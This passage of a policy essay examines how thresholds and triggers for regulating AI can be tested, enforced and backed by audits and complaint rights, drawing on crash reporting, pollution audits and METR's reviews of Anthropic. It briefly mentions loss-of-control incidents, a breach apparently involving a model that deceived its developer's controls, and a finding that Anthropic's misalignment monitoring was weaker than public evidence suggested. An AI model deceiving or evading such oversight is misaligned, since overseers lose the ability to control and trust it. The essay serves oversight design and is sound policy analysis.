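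In 2021, NHTSA refused to set a minimum amount of damage, arguing that the same dent might be reportable for a small developer that paid an outside garage but not for a large manufacturer with its own workshop. The $1,000 threshold brings back this problem, but the harm is limited because any of the rule's other criteria can trigger a report on its own. A company gains nothing from a low repair estimate if its vehicle drove into something. The crashes left out are mainly minor ones in which another vehicle hit the automated one.

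Dropping the monthly confirmations was harder to justify. In 2021, NHTSA defended them by saying that without them it could not know whether a company "had nothing to report or was simply ignoring its reporting obligations". The same uncertainty surrounds California's incident reports and New York's hiring audits. NHTSA estimated that each confirmation took no more than 15 minutes. For 110 companies, that is at most 330 hours a year, less than 2% of the time the industry now spends on the order. NHTSA still compares the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints, which will reveal some unreported crashes but probably few minor ones.

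The order shows how a low threshold for harm can work, but it doesn't cover near misses. NHTSA declined to add them in 2026 because of the extra work for companies, so companies still don't have to report when an automated car narrowly avoids hitting a child.

### Acting below the threshold

If a regulator can act below a threshold, staying just under it is no longer safe. The AI Act gives the European Commission this power. *Recital 111* presents it as a complement to the compute threshold, and under Commission guidance on Article 51, the Commission can use it on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

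Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists criteria for the Commission to consider, including a model's size, training data and compute, test results, and the number of businesses that use it. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The power to designate models could therefore reach a distilled model with little training compute of its own, or one that became much more capable after training.

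The Commission does not appear to have used this power. It has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, so the absence of designations is little evidence of how willing it is to make them.

The European Commission has used a similar power under the Digital Markets Act. In April 2024, it designated Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for iPads, even though iPadOS had slightly too few ordinary users to meet every threshold. It had 11 times the required number of business users. The investigation took almost eight months, and a developer might replace an AI model in that time.

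For providers, the main drawback is that they can't be sure in advance that a model under 10^25 FLOP will escape the heavier duties. Designation is also slow to undo. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must wait at least six months before asking for reassessment, and the European Commission will consider only "objective, detailed and new reasons".

### Random review

Random review makes it pointless to plan around a threshold, because an organisation may face a review wherever it stands. It deters a company from breaking the rules if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If *p* is the chance of a review, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain, this means:

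*p × F > G, so p > G/F*

If a violation gains $1 million and the penalty is $15 million, the chance of a review must exceed 1/15, or about 6.7%, for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. This assumes that a review always finds the violation. If reviews find it only half the time, the chance must exceed about 13.3%.

The penalty matters as much as the number of reviews. The AI Act allows fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which would not deter a company that gains more than that from a violation, even if a review were certain. Under the crash-reporting order, the fine is up to $27,874 per violation per day, so a report that is 180 days late could cost about $5 million. If hiding the crash was worth $100,000, a 2% chance of discovery would be enough to deter the company.

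If each of 1,000 AI systems has a 6.7% chance of being randomly reviewed each year, there would be about 67 reviews a year, costing $13.4 million at $200,000 each. If ten of the systems are dangerous, these reviews would find fewer than one of them in an average year. Random review is therefore a poor way to find dangerous systems and is useful mainly as a deterrent. Brazil's federal government used a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for corruption. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that an audit reduced later corruption by 8%.

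A company can also respond to random reviews by preparing for the questions it expects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting auditors set their own criteria instead of checking the ones a company has chosen. In He's simulation, an outcome backstop reduced harm much more than unpredictable audit margins did.

### Inspectors who chose their own targets

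The best test of random inspections, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), gives reason for caution. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, but inspectors could still choose which factories got their usual ones.

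The factories with extra inspections complied only slightly better than the others. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose, and the regulator mostly reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters. Doubling the chance of an inspection deters little if the penalty for an ordinary violation is close to zero.

The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing which factories to inspect. When the regulator chose, it concentrated on the factories it expected to be dirtiest. Half of the factories received less than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. The researchers estimated that inspections of factories the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate comes from simulations based on the experiment,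 so it is less certain than the finding that the extra inspections did little.

Gujarat's inspectors knew their industries and could draw on the results of earlier visits. An AI regulator starts with few past cases and no visible signs of violations, such as a smoking chimney, so its first choices of target may be hardly better than random. The case for letting the regulator choose targets should become stronger as it gains experience.

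### Arbitrary or captured enforcement

Officials who can choose whom to review may spare powerful companies, single out unpopular ones or do nothing. New York's consumer department overlooked most of the potential violations that state auditors found at the same companies. The Federal Reserve could have applied the full liquidity requirements to banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank, but chose not to.

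Discretionary powers can also fall out of use. After the 2008 financial crisis, a council of US regulators gained the power to place large nonbank financial companies under stricter supervision. It designated four, but none was still designated by the end of 2018. MetLife had won a court case, while General Electric's finance arm had shrunk substantially, which was the kind of change the regulators wanted. Mehta notes that the council tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026, and concludes that even mature schemes depend on political cycles.

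The Gujarat experiment doesn't refute this objection. It measured how much pollution fell, and an inspector could reduce pollution while sparing a friend's factory. The regulator had also agreed to let researchers study its work, which a captured regulator would be less likely to do.

Lawmakers can limit discretion without abolishing it. Mehta suggests "guided discretion", in which a public index shows how fast AI capabilities are advancing. Officials would still decide on safeguards, but they would have to address the index publicly. Banking supervisors already work this way with a measure of how fast credit is growing relative to the economy. Lawmakers can also let officials add reviews but not cancel them. A captured regulator could still fail to review companies below the threshold, but it could not exempt a company that had crossed it.

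A few random reviews would help check officials' choices about which companies to review. Suppose a regulator can carry out 50 reviews a year and uses ten of them on companies picked at random from those its staff had decided to leave alone. If those ten reviews find no serious problems, the regulator can be 95% confident that no more than about 26% of the companies left alone have them. After five years of such results, the figure would fall to about 6%. If the random reviews keep finding serious problems, the staff are choosing the wrong targets, whatever their reasons.

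## Periodic independent evaluation of thresholds

Reviewers can test a threshold by looking for serious cases that it missed, much as a regulator can check how well its staff choose targets by randomly reviewing companies they had left alone. GAO evaluated a threshold this way when it counted how many failed banks had met the capital trigger before they failed. For AI, such an evaluation asks whether the rule would lead anyone to examine the dangerous systems. Thorough tests of one model can help show whether that model is dangerous, but they reveal little about the rule, because the models that a bad threshold misses are often ones that nobody tests.

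### Reading a trigger that has never opened a review

Suppose a trigger catches a share *s* of serious events, and *n* such events occur. If the trigger is equally likely to catch each one, independently of the others, the probability that no review opens is:

*(1 − s)^n*

The probability that a trigger that catches 5% of serious events will miss ten in a row is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. For a trigger that catches 60%, it is 0.4^10, or about 0.0001. A trigger's failure to open any reviews can therefore be strong evidence that it is weak, but only if someone knows that serious events took place. The last column of the table shows how an observer who began with even odds between these two triggers should judge one that has never opened a review.

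| Serious events | Chance of silence if the trigger catches 5% | Chance of silence if it catches 60% | Chance that it is the weak trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 99.98% |

Officials who treat a lack of reports as good news are assuming that the first row applies. If California's first annual total of critical safety incidents is zero, they won't be able to interpret it without a rough idea of how many serious events occurred.

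Assuming that a trigger misses each event independently is generous, because a trigger that requires an injury will miss every near miss, even if it catches most accidents in which someone gets hurt. Reviewers should therefore calculate the share caught separately for each type of event.

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by catching some fish, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate the number of serious AI incidents. Suppose journalists know of 12 incidents in a year and insurers know of 10, with four on both lists. The journalists found 40% of the insurers' incidents. If they also found 40% of all incidents, the total is 12 / 0.4 = 30. The two lists contain 18 different incidents, so about 12 more are on neither. If incidents that reach the newspapers are also more likely to lead to insurance claims,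 the overlap is larger than it would be by chance, and the true total is higher than 30.

### How to back-test a trigger

Reviewers start by collecting past events and near misses from sources that don't depend on the trigger, such as court records, insurance claims, security researchers and companies' own logs. For a law on frontier models, the Hugging Face breach is an obvious test event. The reviewers should decide which events the trigger ought to catch before they apply it, because seeing the results first could tempt them to redefine "serious" to match. They also need harmless events to measure false alarms.

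Next, two people separately apply the trigger as written, using only what the company knew at the time. Their disagreements show where the wording is unclear. If both readers think three of 20 serious events meet the definition, and only one would add another four, the trigger catches between 15% and 35% of the events, depending on who interprets it. The readers should also note when the trigger would have opened a review, because a late review may be of little use, as with bank capital.

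The reviewers then change the threshold's wording or level, one element at a time. A hypothetical regulator has records of 20 serious events and 180 minor ones, and each report leads to a check that costs $10,000.

| Wording | Serious events caught | Minor events caught | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control that causes an injury | 3 of 20 | 1 of 180 | $40,000 |
| Loss of control, with or without an injury | 12 of 20 | 20 of 180 | $320,000 |
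| Loss of control or forbidden internet access | 17 of 20 | 70 of 180 | $870,000 |

Dropping the injury condition catches nine more serious events, at about $31,000 each. Adding forbidden internet access catches another five, at $110,000 each. A legislature might accept the first change and refuse the second, but it would know that refusing meant missing those five events. For a numerical threshold, reviewers would test higher and lower levels and look for a cluster of cases just short of triggering a review.

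Evaluators should publish the uncertainty along with the share of events a trigger caught. If it caught 3 of 20 events, the share is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If it caught 15 of 100, the interval would run from about 9% to 24%. With few events, evaluators can use an early back-test to identify a trigger that catches almost nothing, but they can't reliably distinguish a mediocre trigger from a poor one.

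Finally, the rule-maker has to respond by a fixed date. One model is American transport law. When the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, makes a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons if it refuses. Publication alone may achieve little. GAO warned Congress about relying on bank capital in 1991 and was still documenting the same weakness 20 years later.

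However much data it uses, a back-test shows only how companies behaved under the old rule, and they may behave differently under a new one. In the example, once forbidden internet access counts, a company might permit more internet access so that less of it counts. This is the main reason to repeat the back-test every year or two.

### Reviews that the law already requires

SB 53 requires an annual review of the definitions that determine which companies it covers. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend to the Legislature whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The review does not include "critical safety incident", the term that determines what those companies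 must report. The Legislature has no deadline for responding to the recommendations.

This review replaced the California Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage by regulation, and the department responsible for it can only advise. But legislators expected the coverage threshold to become outdated. In findings reproduced by AGORA, they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

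Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have become more efficient. The Commission decides when that is. Under Article 112 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must consider every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices, and must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, they will become 256 times larger between reports. Neither article requires a count of the dangerous models or serious incidents that the thresholds missed.

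### California's 2026 laws and report

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditing AI. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 concerns the standards auditors apply. As amended in June, it set up a seven-member commission, with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The commission would write a minimum standard for checking that a system complies with state law and an advanced standard for systems that go well beyond what the law requires. Auditors with enough expertise to apply the advanced standard could become "independent verification organizations". Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

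The June text also required the commission to review its standards at least once a year, although it would be reviewing its own work. A compliance audit has a more basic limitation, because the auditor takes the legal definition as given. A company that reported every critical safety incident, as SB 53 defines the term, would pass even if the definition left out nearly everything that mattered.

California reviewed the incident definition in 2026, but outside the annual process. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster and to convene experts on strengthening the state's rules. The order sought proposals to extend the definition to "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). The resulting report appeared on 18 November,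 and its recommendations include wider incident reporting, state baseline standards, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

That is fast for a government. The agency that wrote the report consulted four outside experts, but according to the Governor of California, it also consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which administers the definition and had told legislators that the breach did not meet it. A review that follows a scandal also tends to focus on the gap it exposed. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, California might not have looked at the definition.

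### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Companies have also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a team from METR access much like an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. An auditor who only checks a company against its own safety framework will take the company's thresholds as given, as a compliance auditor in California would.

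METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outside evaluation can achieve. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

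METR disclosed that it based its review on Anthropic's internal Risk Report alone, and described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made only small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities soon becomes outdated. Twenty days after the review appeared, Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. They propose combining periodic assessments of what changes slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of what changes fastest.

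In its November review, METR considered the threshold for automated research as well as Anthropic's July models. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much better access this time, but readers could not see most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss.

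Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An evaluator could back-test these updates by applying the old and new versions of each threshold to the same models and publishing any difference in the results. This would help outsiders tell whether a change was a correction or an attempt to avoid the threshold.

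In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR had about 35 employees, some with close friends at AI companies. It accepts free use of the companies' models but no cash, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to investors in Anthropic through a chain of grants, but acknowledges that part of this is conjecture. METR discloses the social ties and, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, acknowledges that relying on good relations with companies affected its process and some of its judgements.

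METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, which suggests that METR does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. METR's staffing may also improve, since it received about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August, according to its *Updates*. But Gyges is right that a company can end a voluntary arrangement, which gives the evaluator a reason to be tactful.

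### Who should pay the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For two years, they randomly placed about half of 473 factories under a new system with several changes:

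- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%, so the audits caught at most about 12% of the violators (7 / 59). Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as with Chinese cities' blue-sky days. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliant. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

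The trial is strong evidence that an outside audit can be nearly worthless when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. It is weaker evidence about which reform matters most, because the researchers introduced the reforms together. Repeating some of the measurements might have achieved much of the effect even if factories had continued to pay their auditors.

AI companies that hire their own auditors under the accord will be closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. An alternative would be to charge every covered developer a fee, pay auditors from the common fund and assign them at random from California's register. A second team could repeat part of the work. Brundage and colleagues also want researchers to explore other ways of paying auditors, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

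The analogy with pollution audits has limits. A technician can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the result with the auditor's, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Assigning evaluators at random also does little if only two or three organisations can do the work. And METR takes no fees from Anthropic. The pressure it faces comes from its need for access, so a legal right of access would remove that pressure, but a central fund would not.

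### Predictable dates

Many American air monitors measure fine particles only once every six days, on a schedule that the federal government publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to show that the air over the monitored areas was about 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. Traffic and weekends cannot easily explain this, since a six-day cycle moves through every day of the week. The gap was larger when a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more public warnings about air quality on monitored days, which suggests that local officials helped arrange the improvement.

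Even a 1.6% gap can decide a case near a threshold. Suppose a city's annual limit is 12 units and its air averages 12.15 on unmonitored days. If monitored days are 1.6% cleaner, the official average is 11.96 and the city complies, although its true average is about 12.12.

Evaluations of AI thresholds should have exact, public deadlines, because otherwise the rule-maker can postpone an awkward one. Companies should not know in advance which weeks of their records the reviewers will read. If reviewers always read the last month before the deadline, a company could postpone its riskiest tests until the month after. Reviewers can avoid this by drawing records at random from the whole year.

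Coverage dates create a similar problem. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July, so a developer could keep a worrying model out of such a report by finishing the model on 16 July. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews after new releases, which would reduce the benefit of waiting.

### Cost, expertise and looser rules

Back-testing costs little compared with reviewing systems. If two people each spend four hours on every one of the hypothetical regulator's 200 events, the work takes 1,600 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs $240,000, slightly more than one full review at $200,000. Collecting the events would add to the cost, particularly if companies resist handing over their logs.

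Scarce expertise is a bigger obstacle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check. This is a serious problem for capability thresholds, which concern catastrophes that have not happened, so reviewers have no past cases to test them against. It matters less for incident triggers, because deciding whether a definition covers a known break-in takes good records and a careful reading of the law, and only sometimes a theory of what the model was trying to do.

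The few available experts move between the organisations concerned. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, discloses that one of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit work. This would protect independence but make qualified auditors even scarcer for a while.

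Frequent evaluation could also make the rules unstable, as they were under the trial-and-error regulator in He's simulation. Lawmakers could measure every year what share of events the trigger catches, but change the trigger at most every second year, with notice. They might also agree to act only if the share falls below a set level, such as 50%. That level would itself be a threshold, and people would soon argue about which borderline events to count.

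Evaluation can also lead to a looser threshold. Each scheduled review gives companies a chance to lobby, and they usually have more money and a more direct interest than the people a rule protects. Experts have already recommended raising the EU's compute threshold tenfold, and NHTSA narrowed its crash-reporting order after four years. Loosening a rule is sometimes right, since a back-test may show that a condition produces hundreds of reports but none of a serious problem.

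Lawmakers can make it harder to loosen a threshold quietly by requiring a back-test of any proposed change that lists the past events the new wording would miss. In the invented example, anyone who wanted to add an injury condition would have to name the nine serious events that would no longer count. California's legislators had no such list when they added a similar condition to SB 53 in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change in one line of its synopsis of the amendments and did not estimate how many incidents it would exclude.

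## Complaint and petition rights for affected people

A back-test may show that a threshold misses serious cases, but lawmakers can take years to change it. People harmed by an AI system often notice a problem much sooner, because they experience individual failures that don't show up in an average. If their complaints can open a review, one can begin even when the system doesn't meet the threshold.

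In its first quarter, the hypothetical hospital's AI model made 200 errors on night patients and 270 on everyone else. If one in ten of the patients it sorted wrongly complained, night patients would send 20 of the 47 complaints, or 43%, although they are only 10% of arrivals. Anyone who grouped the complaints by time of day would see the pattern, even though the overall error rate of 4.7% does not trigger a review. But some people complain less readily than others. If only one in 40 of the affected night patients complained, perhaps because many were very ill, they would send five of 32 complaints, or 16%, which is easy to overlook.

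### Four strengths of right

Complaint rights differ in what they oblige officials to do. The weakest lets a person report a problem, but officials may ignore the report. A stronger right entitles the person to an answer, and an even stronger one sets a deadline for it. The strongest also lets the person challenge a refusal in court.

| Right | Who can use it | Must officials answer? | Deadline | Court challenge to a refusal |
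|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report under SB 53 | Anyone | No | None | No specific right |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement | Not under the Act itself | None in the Act | Only under ordinary national law |
| US nuclear safety petition | Anyone | Yes | Internal targets only | Generally none |
| UK online safety super-complaint | Eligible organisations | Yes | 30 days, then 90 | No appeal, only ordinary judicial review |
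| EU data protection complaint | The person whose data are at issue | Yes | Three months for news of progress or an outcome | Yes |
| US endangered species petition | Any interested person | Yes | 90 days, then 12 months from filing | Yes |

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than AI, shows why a right to go to court can matter. From 2016, software took welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and billed people who then seemed to have earned too much for the benefits they had received. Anyone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could see the mistake. After many complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and reported in April 2017, but the government kept relying on averaged income alone until November 2019. It stopped shortly before conceding, in a recipient's court case,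 that a debt calculated this way was invalid.

### Reports under SB 53

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same portal as developers, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from California's Office of Emergency Services, but they must use the same definition of an incident. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a report to include the reasons the incident qualifies. To report an incident in the category that covers deception, a member of the public would have to know what a model had done to its own developer's controls. When Hugging Face disclosed the July breach, it could not have said whose model was responsible, let alone whom the model had deceived.

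The office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Its annual summary covers incidents it has reviewed, so even the totals can omit public reports that nobody reads. The law doesn't require the office to reply to these reports either. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the Legislature and governor may receive the reports with companies' trade secrets removed.

The public's right to report therefore adds a source of information but does little to correct narrow drafting. A stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone is outside the definition, no matter who reports it. If California widens the definition, the public will be able to report more kinds of incidents.

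### Two European complaint systems

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The complainant does not need to have suffered harm. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. National procedures may give complainants further rights.

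The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a narrower but stronger right to complain. Under Article 77, they can complain only about the use of their own personal data. The data protection authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and tell them the outcome. Article 78 lets them go to court if the authority ignores the complaint, gives them no news for three months, or makes a binding decision they disagree with. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that judges must be able to fully review the substance of such a decision. However, complainants cannot insist on a particular penalty, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an authority need not take corrective action over every breach.

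The three-month deadline is also fairly easy to meet, because a letter reporting progress is enough. From 2027, a separate EU regulation will generally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, with extensions for complex cases.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from whoever used a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and they must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A job applicant could use this explanation to prepare a complaint. But if the software's provider has classified it as exempt from the high-risk category, the employer can reply that Article 86 doesn't apply.

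The applicant could then complain under Article 85 that the classification was wrong. The authority could ask for the provider's written reasons, so one complaint could expose a misclassified system that officials would otherwise have to find themselves. Under the GDPR, the applicant could also challenge how the software used personal data, and go to court if the authority did nothing.

### Super-complaints in the UK

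British law lets certain organisations make a "super-complaint" about a whole market or a widespread practice, which the regulator must answer. The consumer group Which? sent one about home and travel insurance to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on 23 September 2025, and the FCA responded on 18 December, according to HFW's *FCA response to Which? super-complaint*. The response took 86 days, within the legal limit of 90.

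Insurance Post's *FCA partly rebuffs Which? but widens insurance crackdown* reports that the FCA denied doing too little about claims handling but accepted that there were problems with complex policies and sales practices. Sobers, writing for Which?, says the regulator also agreed to launch two targeted investigations. The FCA was already working on insurance, so it is hard to tell how much the complaint added, but the regulator had to answer it.

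The same idea now applies to social media, search engines and other online services. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a complaint may concern a feature or conduct that "is, appears to be, or presents a material risk of" causing significant harm. It can therefore cover a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, as most of SB 53's categories cannot. The conditions for bringing one are stricter. *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* require an organisation to meet all four of these criteria:

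- it represents users of online services, the public, or a particular group of either
- its governance allows it to act independently of the companies the Act regulates, though it may accept their money
- it routinely makes significant expert contributions to public discussion of online safety
- it can be relied on to have due regard to the guidance of Ofcom, the communications regulator

The evidence must be relevant, current and objective. A complaint about a single company must also be particularly important or affect a particularly large number of people. Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether the complaining organisation is eligible and 90 more to answer the complaint, and it must publish its reasons. It can pause the time limit while it waits for information from the complainant, but not while it waits for information from the company.

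Before the scheme began, the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that the number of interested organisations "could be significant". By 16 July 2026, more than six months after the start, Ofcom had received no super-complaints, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Organisations may still have been gathering evidence, since Ofcom published its final guidance only in February, or they may have found it easier to contact Ofcom informally. The four criteria may also exclude too many organisations, in which case the complaint right has the same drafting problem as the thresholds it is meant to back up.

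### Petitions for species and reactors

Under the US Endangered Species Act, any interested person can petition the government to protect a species. Officials have 90 days, where practicable, to decide whether the petition contains substantial evidence that protection may be warranted. If it does, they must review the species and decide within 12 months of receiving the petition. This is a graduated trigger, with a quick check for every petition and a full review for those that pass. Petitioners can sue over a missed deadline or a refusal.

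Outsiders have used the right to petition well. In *Citizen Involvement in the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, Brosi and Biber (2012) found that the species outsiders had petitioned or sued over were on average more threatened than those officials had chosen themselves. The outsiders' species were also more likely to conflict with development, which may be why officials had not chosen them.

But officials can meet the deadline without protecting the species, by finding that protection is warranted but "precluded" by more urgent work. Hundreds of species have waited after such a finding, some for decades. The number of requests also rose sharply, from about 20 species a year before 2007 to more than 1,200 in total between 2007 and 2010. Lawsuits over deadlines then took up much of the time officials needed to make the decisions. In 2011, the government settled with two environmental groups and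 promised decisions on about 250 waiting species over six years. Since 2016, a petition may cover only one species.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a weaker system. Under section 2.206 of its rules, anyone can ask it to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) counted 38 petitions from fiscal years 2013 to 2016, none of which led to an order.

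If every petition had the same chance of success, 38 failures in a row would rule out a success rate above about 7.6% with 95% confidence. The count does not show how many petitions deserved an order, or how often the NRC dealt with a problem in other ways. The auditors found that staff generally followed their guidance, but that the criteria for accepting and rejecting petitions were unclear. The NRC had also promised to assess the process periodically, but the auditors found no sign that it had ever done so.

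Petitioners get a reasoned answer if the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts their petition for review. NRC's *Director's Decisions on Completed 2.206 Petitions* explains that the answer includes the staff's evaluation and the results of any inspection. But the NRC's deadlines are only internal targets, and auditors found that one proposed decision in their sample was 56 days late. Some petitioners complained that the staff who judged their petitions had also made the decisions being challenged. They could seldom take the matter further, because American courts mostly let agencies decide when not to enforce a rule.

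The difference between the two systems fits the view that a right to go to court makes officials take petitions more seriously, but it doesn't prove it, because listing a species and shutting down a reactor are very different decisions.

### People who don't know that a system judged them

New York City received only two complaints about hiring software, partly because rejected candidates may never learn that software scored them. The AI Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. This duty does not cover systems that providers have classified as exempt, and the omnibus postponed it along with the other high-risk rules.

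Even people who know about the software may not recognise the harm. If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, each rejected woman sees only her own rejection. An organisation that collected results from many applicants could find the gap, but it would need about 370 men and 370 women for an 80% chance of detecting it statistically. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and member states may allow such organisations to act without that authorisation.

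Complaints are least useful for dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. For example, when a model misbehaves inside a company's test environment, nobody outside the company has a harm to complain about.

### What it costs to prevent a flood

A petition right open to everyone sometimes attracts an overwhelming number of petitions, as the species petitions show, but not always. The NRC received fewer than ten petitions a year, and its *2.206 Petition Documents* listed two under consideration in July 2025. AI systems that make decisions about millions of people would probably attract many more complaints, most of them about individual grievances.

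Some NRC staff spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. Suppose an AI authority receives 2,000 complaints a year, 40 of which point to a serious problem. At $150 an hour, spending 150 hours on each complaint would cost $45 million. If the authority first spent an hour checking each one and gave only 100 the full 150 hours, the total would be $2.55 million. But if those 100 included only 32 of the serious complaints, the authority would have dismissed the other eight.

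Several people may complain about the same fault, so wrongly dismissing one complaint is less likely to prevent a review. If screening wrongly dismisses one serious complaint in five, it will dismiss all of five complaints about the same fault only about once in 3,000 times, provided the mistakes are independent. They aren't independent if a screening rule excludes that kind of harm, because the rule will dismiss every complaint about it.

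Collective complaints reduce the number of cases and usually bring better evidence. The burden falls mainly on the organisations that prepare them and on people whom no organisation represents. According to Ofcom's *Guidance on super-complaints under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2026), Which? objected that a group for older people might discover a harm without having published anything on online safety. The OSA Network, a coalition of campaigners, argued that gathering evidence should not fall to civil society alone. Ofcom replied that complainants need not prove causation conclusively, and that it may still look into issues raised by an ineligible group. However, Ofcom cannot investigate an individual's complaint, according to its *Online safety super-complaints* (2026).

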